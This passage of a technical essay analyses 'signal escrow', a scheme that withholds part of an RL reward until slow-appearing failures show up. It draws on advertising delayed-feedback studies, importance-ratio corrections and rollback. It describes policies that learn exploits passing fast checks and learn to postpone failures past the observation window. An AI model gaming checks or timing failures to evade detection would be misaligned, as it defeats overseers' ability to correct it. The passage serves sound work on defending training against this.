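| 16 days | 80% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 35% |
| 30 days | 95% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 29% |
| 60 days | 99.8% | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 28% |

Any window from 10 to 25 days keeps the total within 12% of its minimum, so rough estimates of L and c are enough. If Lπ is smaller than cτ, the formula gives a negative number, and the trainer should settle immediately. The term c mainly represents staleness, the number of policy updates since the rollout. Treating c as a fixed amount per day is a simplification.

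### Where the formula fails

Real delays are often not exponential. In online advertising, the delayed event is a conversion, which is a purchase or other action the advertiser wants after a click. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that conversion delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard family of distributions and can change over time.

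*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a 2020 dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. An exponential curve that matches the first day would put 99.8% of conversions within a week. If the rest were instead spread evenly up to day 30, only 67% would come within a week.

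A long tail of slow failures can make the best window much shorter than the formula suggests. Suppose that 60% of failures take one day on average and 40% take 50 days, with L, π and c as before. The overall mean is 20.6 days, for which the formula gives a window of 18 days. The best window is about 4 days, with a total loss of 0.46 per rollout, compared with 0.64 for the 18-day window. By day 4 nearly all the fast failures have appeared, and the slow ones arrive too rarely to justify waiting longer. The 4-day window still misses 38% of failures.

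The trainer also has to estimate τ, and the average delay of the failures seen so far is too low because the slowest failures haven't appeared yet. If the true mean is 10 days and the window is also 10 days, the observed failures took only 4.2 days on average, and the trainer sees failures in 6.3% of rollouts instead of 10%. With these two numbers, the formula gives a window of 8.5 days, although the best window is 16. If the trainer shortens the window to 8.5 days and estimates again, the next result is shorter still. Repeating this eventually leads to a window of about 4.5 days, which catches 36% of failures.

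The formula also assumes that the policy has no effect on τ, so it gives poor results when a policy learns to postpone failures. In the running example, suppose that exploits still fail 80% of the time, but after 40 days on average instead of 10. With a 16-day window, the break-even share rises from 35% to over 99%. Recalculating the window with τ = 40 shortens it to 9 days, because each day of waiting now reveals fewer failures, and a shorter window favours slow exploits even more. The optimum is therefore useful for accidental defects but not for failures that the policy can learn to postpone. The small random sample of entries with a much longer window is a better safeguard against those failures.

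### Why "no failure yet" is not success

Statisticians call an outcome censored if they know only that it hadn't happened by a certain time. The standard example is the death of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. Counting her as a permanent survivor makes the treatment look too good, and leaving her out discards the fact that she has survived so far. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, uses that fact without treating it as final.

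*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) deals with conversions that can take up to a month. Chapelle trained one model to predict whether a user would convert and another to predict the delay. A user who hasn't converted counts as someone who won't convert once the predicted delay has passed, and has little influence on training before then.

The same model works for failures. Let p be the probability that a piece of work will ever fail. The probabilities of the two possible records are:

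failure at age d: p × (1/τ)e^(−d/τ)

no failure by age a: 1 − p + pe^(−a/τ)

The second formula adds up the two explanations for a clean record: the work is sound, or it will fail later. The trainer fits p and τ by finding the values that make the whole set of records most probable, including the unfinished ones. This avoids the shrinking window in the earlier example. The probability that work with a clean record will still fail is then:

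pe^(−a/τ) / (1 − p + pe^(−a/τ))

| Days without failure | Honest work will still fail (p = 10%) | Exploit will still fail (p = 80%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 6% | 71% |
| 10 | 4% | 60% |
| 16 | 2% | 45% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 17% |

An exploit that has gone ten days without failing is still more likely than not to fail. A clean record over a fixed period is therefore much weaker evidence for some kinds of work than for others.

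Fitting the two models together has had mixed results. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, compared ways of predicting clicks on Twitter's video ads, scoring each by its percentage improvement over always predicting the average click rate. With a deep network, Chapelle's method scored 12.1, ordinary training 7.8 and the best method 13.6. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, used Chapelle's method for hourly updates on Criteo data. It did worse than a model that received no updates. They attribute this to difficulty in getting the method to converge.

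A trainer can also estimate the revelation curve from old records. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) choose a past date, which they call a counterfactual deadline, and discard all later clicks. For the remaining clicks, they compare the conversions known on that date with those known today, which shows how many were still missing at each click age. The deadline must be old enough that the final outcomes are now known. Otherwise, as *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) points out, the users who take longest to convert look like users who never will.

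### How advertising systems set the wait

Advertising systems learn continuously from clicks, and new campaigns quickly make a model outdated. Ktena and colleagues write that even a five-minute delay in updating Twitter's model could do serious damage, but they give no figures.

One solution is to use every ad for training immediately, with the provisional label "no click". If the user clicks later, the system adds a second copy with the label "click". Suppose that 20 of 100 ads eventually get a click. The training data then contains 100 non-clicks and 20 clicks, so the model learns a click rate b of 20/120, or 16.7%. Computing b/(1 − b) recovers the true rate of 20%. Another version gets the same result by weighting the examples differently during training.

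The weighted version scored 11.5 without any wait. Ordinary training scored 8.0 when the system waited one hour before labelling each ad and 11.2 when it waited nine. In a week-long online test, the weighted version earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than ordinary training. In that test, each method served 1% of the traffic, and the system ignored advertisers' budgets.

Yang and colleagues combined a short wait with later corrections. They tried waits from about 2 minutes to 8 hours on an older Criteo dataset, and the best was about 15 minutes, by which time 35% of conversions had arrived. Shorter waits performed slightly worse, and waits of more than an hour performed significantly worse. In a live test, their method achieved a 0.7% higher conversion rate and a 1.8% higher value of sales than the best alternative.

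Waiting nine hours worked better than waiting one hour at Twitter, but waiting more than an hour was harmful on the Criteo data. The two datasets record different events, and the studies also treated late results differently. In the Twitter comparison, the label was final once the wait ended, so a longer wait was the only protection against errors. On the Criteo data, Yang and colleagues could still correct a label after the wait.

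In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) show how much the later correction matters by training models on the Criteo data and on data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They score each model by the probability that it ranks a random click that converts above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Training | Criteo | Taobao |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates after initial training | 0.808 | 0.609 |
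| 15-minute wait, labels final | 0.799 | 0.640 |
| No wait, late conversions corrected | 0.835 | 0.637 |
| 15-minute wait, late conversions corrected | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 15-minute wait, all outcomes confirmed and reweighted | 0.839 | 0.648 |
| True outcome known immediately | 0.843 | 0.654 |

On the Criteo data, updating the model with labels that became final after 15 minutes was worse than not updating it, because 65% of the users who eventually converted were labeled as non-buyers. The harm was smaller on the Taobao data, where 55% of conversions arrived within 15 minutes. When the system corrected the labels for late conversions, the length of the wait made little difference.

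Gu and colleagues' method also adds a second copy of each click that didn't convert, once enough time has passed to be fairly sure it won't. They tried delays of 1 to 9 days and found that three days worked best, with little change at longer delays. They infer that the first use of an example keeps the model up to date, while the second mainly removes bias. In a live test, the conversion rate rose by 8.5%, but the comparison model received no updates, so part of the gain came from fresher data.

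Signal escrow similarly uses the first part of the reward for speed and the settlement for accuracy. The advertising results suggest that a short observation window is much safer if the trainer can reopen an entry when a failure appears later. The comparison is limited, however, because a late reward applies to an output that the current policy may no longer produce, while a corrected label still describes the click whichever version of the model learns from it.

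Predicting late outcomes is a poor substitute for waiting for them, at least in the slowest cases. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* describes a model that predicts which clicks without a conversion so far will convert later. Its ranking score, on the same scale as in the table, fell from 0.87 to 0.78 as the delay grew. Even a model trained on the true outcomes did somewhat worse on conversions with long delays, so these cases seem inherently harder to predict. If slow software failures are similar, a predictor will be least reliable for the slowest ones, where it would save the most time.

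### How much error a finite window can leave

Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping early. In their model, the user of a chatbot receives a reward at every step after the conversation, and each later step counts for less by a factor γ. The evaluator sees N of these steps. When the evaluator compares two policies on that basis, the estimated difference in their value is off by at most:

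γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards for a step. The proof adds up the largest difference the unseen steps could make. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.38 after 30. The limit shrinks by 10% with each step, so it declines exponentially, like the undiscovered failures in the revelation curve.

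A second result applies this limit to an evaluator who chooses between two outcomes. It assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she usually picks the better outcome but makes more mistakes when the two are close. Suppose one outcome is better by 1 and she would choose it 73% of the time if she could see everything. After 30 steps, the theorem guarantees that her probability of choosing it is between 65% and 80%. After 10 steps, it guarantees only a range of 11% to 98%. These are worst cases, and the simulated shops showed large gains from limited hindsight.

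The theorem requires bounded rewards and a γ below 1, and its result depends largely on γ. The limit on the error falls below 1 after 21 steps if γ = 0.9, but only after about 460 if γ = 0.99. The error shrinks because later consequences count for less, whether or not failures show up early. If each step is a day and γ = 0.9, a program that destroys a company's records after a year has almost the same value as one that doesn't. The theorem also ignores the drawbacks of waiting, so a longer window always looks better and the theorem can't be used to choose a length.

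### What deferred pay adds

Employers face a similar decision when the effects of an employee's work take years to appear. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021), an economic theory paper, asks when the employer should pay. Waiting lets the employer use more information, but the employee is more impatient than the employer and may need the money sooner to keep a steady standard of living.

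Hoffmann and colleagues measure the value of the information with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a record is under good work and under bad work. In the running example, a record without failures is 1.9 times as probable for honest work as for an exploit after 10 days, 2.5 times after 16 days and 3.8 times after 30. The ratio can't exceed 4.5, however long the window, because 90% of honest work and 20% of exploits never fail. A better check can raise this limit.

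Unlike an employee, a policy has no living expenses, and a delayed reward is worth the same to it unless the designer adds a discount. Waiting instead hurts the trainer, because the feedback becomes stale. An employee who knows the contract in advance can also change her behaviour before the first payment, so a long deferral can deter her from the first day. A policy changes only after rewards arrive, so a long deferral leaves it uncorrected until the first settlement. In a 2017 draft, Hoffmann and colleagues also find that pay should come sooner if the employee has better alternatives elsewhere, a consideration with no obvious counterpart in training.

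The 2019 working paper, also called *Only time will tell*, shows that the best contract for an impatient employee who doesn't mind risk rewards only the best possible record, on at most two dates. If the employee dislikes risk, Hoffmann and colleagues find that payments should be spread over more dates, and that later dates should require a better record for the same payment. These proofs don't carry over to training, but they give a reason to try a simple schedule first.

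### Fixed, staged and event-triggered settlement

The simplest schedule settles every entry after the same number of days. All the rollouts from one prompt then settle together, so the trainer can compare them, and the policy can't influence the settlement date. But with a 16-day wait, a failure on day 2 doesn't affect the policy until day 16.

An event-triggered schedule closes an entry as soon as a failure appears and keeps the others open until the window ends. With the 16-day window in the example, the failures it catches settle after 6 days on average, and every verdict is the same as before. But the first settlements are then all forfeits, which give no signal once the trainer subtracts their mean. The trainer can instead subtract the average settlement from earlier rollouts whose windows have closed. Confirmed successes also have to enter training when they arrive, or the delayed outcomes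 used to train the policy will all be failures.

Releasing the withheld reward early after a good sign is riskier than forfeiting it early after a failure. A customer's praise on day 2 doesn't rule out a breakdown on day 12, and the policy could learn to ask for praise. The trainer should release the reward early only if the good sign rules out the failures that the observation window is meant to catch.

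A staged schedule releases the withheld share in parts. Suppose the trainer releases half after 5 days and half after 30, an average wait of 17.5 days, and cancels whatever is left if a failure appears. In the running example, this schedule has a break-even share of 41%, compared with 34% for a single release after 17.5 days, so withholding 40% would no longer be enough. In the simple cost model, no staged schedule can have a lower cost than the best single date, because its cost is the weighted average of the costs of its dates.

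Designers may still want stages for reasons the model leaves out. Stages provide some confirmation sooner and limit the damage if the designer has badly misjudged the revelation curve. Gu and colleagues use staged information in a second system, which predicts whether a conversion will come within 1, 3 or 5 days and whether it will come at all. A click from four days ago trains the 1-day and 3-day predictions, but not yet the other two. This approach raised the ranking score from 0.835 to 0.839 on their data and the conversion rate by 6% in a live test. Because the system makes predictions and doesn't hand out rewards, it supports the use of partial results but not a particular release schedule.

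Higher stakes justify a longer window, but only modestly longer when delays are exponential. Multiplying L by 10 adds τ × ln 10, or 23 days in the example, which brings the window to 39 days and catches 98% of failures. With the long-tailed delays from the earlier example, the same increase in L lengthens the best window from 4 days to 69. The shape of the tail therefore matters most for work whose failures do the most harm, such as code that handles payments.

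Some tasks need a longer window because their outcomes take longer to appear. Gu et al. and Yang et al. both note that buyers take longer to decide on expensive products. Gu et al. suggest training a classifier to choose the wait for each product, while Yang et al. tested only a constant wait because the public data don't identify expensive products. In signal escrow, the designer should set the window based on the task, not the output, because otherwise the policy can learn to produce the kind of work that settles soonest.

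## Applying a late result to a policy that has already changed

A trainer can't reverse a training update the way an employer can reclaim an undeserved bonus. By the time the late result arrives, the changed policy has produced new rollouts, and further updates have built on them. The trainer therefore has to apply a result about an old output to a policy that may now produce that output almost never or almost always.

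### How far an exploit spreads before the first settlement

A simple model gives a sense of the scale. It uses the natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much its parameters change. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each output, one update multiplies the probability of each output by exp(η × advantage) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number η sets the step size. Before any settlement, an exploit leads honest work by (1 − h)Δf, where Δf is the difference between their fast scores. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit against honest work by:

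exp(η(1 − h)Δf)

Suppose the exploit starts at 1% of rollouts, η is 0.5, Δf is 0.2 as in the running example, and the policy goes through 50 updates before the first settlement. If nothing is withheld, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or 148, and it reaches 60% of rollouts. Withholding half the reward reduces the factor to 12 and the share to 11%.

Once settlements begin, each update combines the initial rewards for new rollouts with the settlements of old ones. The last two columns of the table show how many more updates are needed to bring the exploit back down to 1%, given the running example's pass rates of 90% for honest work and 20% for the exploit.

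| Withheld share h | Exploit's share after 50 updates | Updates to return to 1%, release or forfeit | Updates to return to 1%, full correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | Never | 15 |
| 0.4 | 17% | 69 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 32 | 8 |
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

All of these figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. They hold only if the trainer doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, since that division cancels the holdback. Most of the difficulty lies in their other assumption, that a settlement acts on the current policy with its full intended strength even though the rollout came from a policy 50 updates older.

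### Why subtracting the old update doesn't work

The trainer could store the parameter change from each update and subtract it if the verdict is bad. In the model above, this would remove the update's effect exactly, because each update adds a fixed amount to the log odds regardless of the other updates.

Ordinary policy gradients don't have this property. If p is the exploit's share of rollouts and the log-odds are the only adjustable parameter, one update changes them by η × p(1 − p) × (1 − h)Δf. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.24 when p is 60%. An early update makes the exploit slightly more common, which makes the next update larger. For small steps, the effect of a single update made at 1% has grown by a factor of 24 by the time the exploit reaches 60%. Subtracting the stored change at that point would remove about 4% of the update's effect.

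Because the policy has already changed, the trainer has to use the late result in a new update. One method stores the rollout without a reward and trains on it when the outcome is known. The other trains on the fast score at once and later adds the difference between that score and the final reward.

### Storing the rollout and replaying it

FutureWorld, the forecasting system by Han and colleagues, uses the first method, with questions at 8 p.m. and answers at 8:30 p.m. the next day. Each day's batch contained 500 yes-or-no questions, and the model made four separate attempts at each. If z is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a forecast with probability p receives:

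reward = −(p − z)²

A forecast of 70% gets a reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. An answer without a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward, so the model can't avoid a bad score by giving a broken answer, as Cursor's model did with broken tool calls. The trainer then uses GRPO to compare the four attempts at each question. It trains the model on the search queries and reasoning that the model wrote, but not on the text that the search tool returned.

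Many questions have no answer by the deadline, for instance because the event was postponed. Over five days of observation, the system couldn't retrieve an answer for an average of 36% of questions, and it discards these permanently. At that rate, about 320 of the 500 daily questions would remain for training. The policy has little chance to exploit the discarding, because the system chooses the questions and the policy's answer doesn't affect whether they resolve. The loss of data is still considerable, and Han and colleagues list it as a limitation. In their separate benchmark of forecasting agents, they wait two days instead of one so that more questions resolve.

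They trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Afterwards they tested the original models and all the daily versions on the same 500 questions on the same day, so daily changes in the news couldn't affect the comparison. Accuracy and calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) generally improved from version to version. The gains covered most subject areas and carried over to multiple-choice and numerical questions, which the models hadn't seen in training. On some days a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

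The results are weaker evidence about delays of more than a day. If the model answers each batch within half an hour, it does so just before the update from the previous evening, so it goes through about one round of training before each rollout's reward arrives. An exploit could hardly spread in that time, and there was no fast score to reward one. The study also compared trained models with untrained ones, not with models that received an immediate reward.

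### Correcting for the changed policy

When the policy has changed more than this, stored rollouts are no longer a fair sample of what it does. The usual remedy is to weight each one by its importance ratio:

ρ = probability of the output under the current policy / probability under the policy that produced it

Each stored output is weighted by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was generated, so an output that is now twice as likely counts double. Averaged over many stored rollouts, the weighted update equals the update from fresh rollouts. If the policy hasn't changed, every ratio is 1, a case that *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calls on-policy.

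The ledger stores the original token probabilities so that the trainer can compute this ratio. PPO records them too, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes PPO's rollout buffer as only a short-term store. An escrow has to keep the data until the entry settles.

The correction is right on average but can be very noisy. In the example with nothing withheld, the exploit rises from 1% to 60% of rollouts in 50 updates, so a stored exploit has a ratio of 60. A thousand stored rollouts contain about ten exploits, which carry 60% of the total weight. The loss of precision is measured by the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of fresh rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate.

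| Updates since the rollout | Exploit's current share | Ratio of a stored exploit | Effective size of 1,000 stored rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 2.7 | 973 |
| 20 | 7% | 6.9 | 737 |
| 30 | 17% | 17 | 282 |
| 40 | 36% | 36 | 77 |
| 50 | 60% | 60 | 28 |

If the trainer withholds half the reward, the effective sample size after 50 updates is about 500 instead of 28. The holdback slows the exploit and also keeps the policy closer to the one that produced the stored rollouts, which leaves more usable data for the settlement. A real policy also changes for many other reasons, so the advantage would be smaller in practice.

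The ratios are more extreme for language models, because the ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become just 1% more probable, the response has a ratio of 145. Trainers therefore usually work with one ratio per token and clip it, replacing any value above a limit with the limit. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains a model to reason about videos, gives the standard reason for clipping, which is that large ratios destabilise training once the policy has moved far from the one that produced the sample.

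Clipping reduces the noise but adds a bias. This bias is a problem for an escrow because the exploits that have spread most have the largest ratios, so clipping weakens the most important corrections the most. Suppose that the trainer applies the full correction v − f to the stored rollouts in the example, after the exploit has reached 60%. The correction averages −0.8 for an exploit and +0.1 for honest work.

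| Weighting | Weight of a stored exploit | Weight of stored honest work | Push against the exploit, relative to fresh rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact ratio | 60 | 0.40 | 100% |
| No ratio | 1 | 1 | 29% |
| Ratio clipped at 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 14% |
| Ratio clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 13% |

Clipping the ratio at 1 leaves only about an eighth of the intended push, and most of that comes from the extra credit for honest work. Omitting the ratio would work better in this case, although it would still give less than a third of the intended push.

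Other forms of clipping behave differently. *RLEP* (2025) mixes fresh rollouts with replayed successes and uses PPO's rule, which multiplies the ratio by the advantage both with and without the clip, then takes the smaller result. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1, the smaller result is the unclipped one. PPO's rule would therefore leave the exploit's weight of 60 unclipped, with all its noise. *RLEP* replays only successes, so its training doesn't test this case.

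### Evidence from replayed training runs

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, show that training can fail when old rollouts are applied to a policy that differs only slightly from the one that produced them. They saved every batch from a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then repeated the updates from the same starting model with the same data, rewards and settings. The second run would have matched the first exactly if not for small numerical differences in the computation. The replayed model improved at first, but its accuracy on a standard mathematics test had fallen almost to zero by step 100. With token ratios clipped at 2, the replayed model followed the original run until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

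Their explanation concerns the baseline. For fresh rollouts, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. For rollouts from another policy it does. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, the average update on a prompt increases a quantity proportional to:

p × [−KL(successful old outputs ‖ current policy) + KL(all old outputs ‖ current policy)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term pulls the current policy towards the old successes. The second term, which comes from the baseline, has no effect while the current and old policies are identical, but pushes the current policy further from the old one once they differ. A further correction called score centering reduced this drift in a second experiment with a smaller model, but the replayed model still fell behind the original run.

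A settlement that subtracts the mean from a group of stored rewards contains the same second term, and the policies in an escrow differ by far more than rounding errors. However, Sheng and colleagues' replayed model learned only from old rollouts, while an escrow also trains on fresh ones, which show what the policy currently does. A small proportion of settlements in each batch should therefore be much safer than pure replay, but nobody seems to have measured how large that proportion can safely be.

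### Training at once and adding the difference later

The second method is Raj's Retroactive Advantage Correction, which withholds nothing. When the late result arrives Δ updates later, the trainer adds this amount to an advantage in the next update:

δ = w(Δ) × α × ρ × (v − f)

Here w(Δ) is the discount for age, α is an overall strength that is normally 1, and ρ is the importance ratio clipped at 1. If the fast score was 1 and the late result is 0.2, the correction is close to −0.8 as long as the policy hasn't changed.

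According to the accompanying theorem, the corrections add up on average to the total difference between late and fast scores, apart from the effect of the age discount. The proof requires the clipped ratio to average 1. Since the ratio can't exceed 1, this is possible only if it is always 1, which means the policy hasn't changed. According to Raj, the average is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. In the example with nothing withheld, this distance is 0.59 after 50 updates, so the clipped ratio averages 0.41.

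Raj tested the method on an artificial problem with three states, two actions and a known best policy. The fast score was noisy, and two slow scores arrived 5, 20 or 50 updates late.

| Method | Error of the resulting policy | Reduction | 95% interval | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast score only | 0.045 | 1 | | 1 |
| Pause until the slow scores arrive | 0.0017 | 27.1 | 20.3 to 98.7 | 26 |
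| Retroactive correction | 0.0009 | 47.9 | 20.9 to 151.3 | 1 |

The difference between 47.9 and 27.1 is weak evidence that correcting later works better than waiting, because the intervals overlap almost completely and the difference disappears without the age discount. A safer conclusion is that the correction was about as accurate as waiting and took a twenty-sixth of the time. Even this comparison is biased towards the correction, because the waiting trainer was idle until each slow score arrived.

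The gain was smaller on larger problems. Averaged over five random problems of each size, the error fell by a factor of 17.9 with three states and two actions, 7.0 with ten states and five actions, and 4.7 with twenty states and eight actions. The distribution of the delays made little difference. In another test, where delays averaged 20 updates, the error fell by a factor of about 9.4 with fixed delays and with each of four kinds of random delay.

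However, all these simulations set the importance ratio to 1, as if the policy had stayed the same between the rollout and its correction. They show that the arithmetic of late corrections works when delay is the only problem, but they don't test what happens when an exploit spreads before the correction is applied.

Raj also tried the method on real text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote one response to each of 500 prompts. The late results came from a trained reward model, and the fast scores came from a scorer with random, untrained weights. The fast scores were misleading, with a correlation of −0.53 with the late results. Raj compared the corrected advantages with the ideal ones, which a trainer would get if the late results were available immediately. With a fixed delay of five steps, the correction reduced the error by a factor of 1.38. With two kinds of variable delay,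 the factors were 1.02 and 0.96, so the error barely fell in one case and rose slightly in the other. The direction of the advantages became more accurate in all three cases. Their cosine similarity to the ideal ones, where 1 means the same direction, rose from −0.22 to between 0.58 and 0.73. Raj did not train a model on any of these scores, so the test can't show how the correction affects training.

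### Which output receives the correction

The text experiment has a more basic problem. When a response's late result arrived, the calculation added the difference to the advantage of the response being processed at that step, which answered a different prompt.

In the standard policy-gradient formula, given in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the advantage of a response multiplies the gradient of that response's own probability. Suppose the script that deletes good customer records earns 1 on the first day, and a correction of −1 arrives two weeks later. If the trainer adds the −1 to the advantage of a tax calculator that the model has just written, the total reward over both programs is correct, but the calculator becomes less likely and the script keeps all the credit it received.

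Over many rollouts, such misplaced corrections have no systematic effect at all. The correction δ concerns an old output A and doesn't depend on the new output B, so its average contribution is:

E[δ] × E[gradient of log π(B)] = 0

The second factor is zero for fresh rollouts, for the same reason that a baseline is harmless (Sheng et al.). The late result therefore only adds noise to the policy's updates. Raj's theorem still holds because it concerns the sum of the corrections, not the direction they move the policy.

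This probably also explains the mixed results on text. A correction from an unrelated prompt can remove only the average gap between the two scorers, which an ordinary baseline would have removed anyway. With variable delays, one response can receive several corrections and the next none, which adds noise.

Raj's formula doesn't have to be used in this way. Its ratio compares the probabilities of the original action, which makes sense only if the update also uses the gradient of that action. The small simulations reduced the error of the policy itself, so there the corrections presumably reached the right actions. In a language model, the trainer has to load the stored output, compute its probability under the current policy and let δ multiply the gradient of that output:

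change in parameters = learning rate × δ × gradient of log π(original output | original prompt)

This takes an extra training pass for each settled rollout, although the model doesn't have to generate anything new. Raj found no measurable slowdown in a version that only updates a queue and adds one number, so that result doesn't cover the extra pass.

With this change, both methods and any design that withholds only part of the reward have to train on a stored output under a policy that no longer matches it.

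### When somebody finds a new fault in old work

Sometimes the late result turns out to be wrong. Suppose a trainer has confirmed thousands of scripts for removing duplicate customers, and months later an auditor notices that the test data never included two different people with the same name. Scripts that merge such people have been passing the test, so every settlement that relied on it is now doubtful.

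The first step is to run the corrected test on the stored scripts. This is possible for code, but not for every kind of work. For example, a trainer can't ask last year's customers whether their television had a feature that nobody recorded at the time. The ledger should therefore keep the evidence behind the verdict and the version of the check, along with the output.

If the corrected test changes a script's result from v to v′, the trainer can apply v′ − v as a further settlement. A script whose score drops from 1 to 0.3 gets −0.7. If a later revision raises the score to 0.5, the script gets +0.2. Applying the full new score each time would count the same work more than once.

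How much the policy gains from a late result depends on its learning method. Some methods estimate the value of each action and can learn from old actions that the current policy would no longer choose, so they routinely re-score stored experience. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) re-scores the whole store whenever its learned reward function changes, because the old rewards would otherwise contradict the new ones. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) adds a language model's scores to a robot's stored actions, and the robot then learns its task in fewer steps than it does from success or failure alone. But stored experience may only speed up learning. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) trained racing agents on five new reward functions, each with and without stored experience from an earlier round. The stored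 experience could help considerably at the start, but the agents ended up driving in much the same way with or without it.

For a language model that learns by policy gradient, re-scored old rollouts are less useful, because the exploit is rare in rollouts collected before it spread. In the example, 100 rollouts from the start contain one exploit, while 100 fresh ones contain 60 and need no importance ratio. The trainer should therefore first add the corrected test to the scoring of new rollouts, as Cursor did with its broken tool calls. Re-scoring the archive is mainly useful for finding out when the exploit appeared and how quickly it spread.

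### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

The trainer can also use that history to decide whether to roll back, which means discarding the current policy and restarting from a checkpoint, a saved earlier version. In the example with nothing withheld, the exploit had reached 60% after 50 updates. Continuing is better here, because 15 more updates with correct rewards would bring the exploit back to 1%, while returning to the starting point would discard the legitimate learning from all 50 updates.

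If the exploit has had longer to spread, such as 200 updates on the fast score alone, the formula gives one honest rollout in about 4.9 million. A policy that learns from samples would almost never produce one, so the corrected reward would have no honest rollouts to reinforce, and the trainer would have to roll back. With half the reward withheld, one rollout in 223 would still be honest, and training could probably recover without a rollback. This may be one of the better arguments for withholding a share even when the trainer can later correct the reward in full.

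A rollback helps only if the trainer corrects the check first, since the policy would otherwise relearn the exploit at the same rate. The trainer also has to restore the optimiser's running averages and any learned scorer, which changed along with the policy.

Some of the discarded learning can be recovered from the stored rollouts. Sheng and colleagues did this without collapse by dropping the rewards and training the original model to imitate the archived outputs, both correct and incorrect, in the order the first run produced them. With one update per batch, the model's success rates stayed within about 1 percentage point of the original run's, on average, on each of four benchmarks. In several settings, repeated training on the last batch alone was enough. On a set of logic puzzles, it reduced the gap between the original model and the fully trained one from 72 points to 0.9.

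After a rollback, a trainer could use this method to restore useful skills within a few updates. But imitation restores everything in the batch, so if 60% of the last batch is exploits, the model quickly learns to produce about 60% exploits again. The trainer would first have to remove every rollout that fails the corrected check. Sheng and colleagues didn't test filtered archives for this purpose, and any exploit the filter missed would also return.

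The order of the batches also matters. Replaying them in reverse raised accuracy on the mathematics test from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, but accuracy fell back to 57% as the model reached the early batches. A trainer who carelessly mixes old and recent rollouts could undo part of the recovery.

*Learning to Adjudicate* (2026), on judging how well products match a shopper's search, restarts from the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began and trains on fresh rollouts together with a few stored successes for each input. It scores stored and fresh answers the same way. The method recomputes the old probabilities with the current model before each update and does not correct for the policies that originally wrote the stored answers. Omitting this correction is less of a problem with successes, because the trainer wants the model to produce more of them anyway. Stored failures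 could drive the policy away from its old outputs in the way that Sheng and colleagues describe.

### When a settlement becomes final

New evidence about old work can keep arriving indefinitely, so the ledger needs a rule for when a settlement becomes final. No published system seems to have such a rule for training rewards, and the following is derived from the examples above.

The observation window depends on how many days or months failures take to appear, but the date of finality should depend on how much the policy has changed over successive updates. In the example, 1,000 stored rollouts have an effective sample size of 737 after 20 updates but only 77 after 40. A trainer could close an entry for good once the effective sample size of its batch drops below, say, a tenth of the original. Entries can stay open for months if the policy changes slowly. If it changes quickly, some will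 reach this point before their first verdict, and the trainer then needs to withhold a larger share of the reward or lower the learning rate.

Only the reward should become final at the closing date. A failure that appears later can still reveal a gap in the check, help retrain the fast scorer or help identify the last clean checkpoint. The trainer should therefore keep records much longer than it keeps entries open. Deleting the records at settlement would save storage but make it impossible to trace the exploit in the duplicate-customer scripts to its start.

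The rule should also treat results that raise a reward the same way as results that lower it. If the trainer reopens entries only for newly discovered failures, sound work that the check wrongly rejected never regains its reward, and the policy keeps avoiding that kind of work. If the trainer reopens entries only for appeals, exploits that passed the check keep their reward. The closing date, like the observation window, shouldn't depend on the output itself.

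## What waiting costs in learning speed, and how to reduce the cost

A longer observation window slows the correction of mistakes. Most proven results about this slowdown are for problems much simpler than language-model training.

### Fewer correction cycles, older data and more storage

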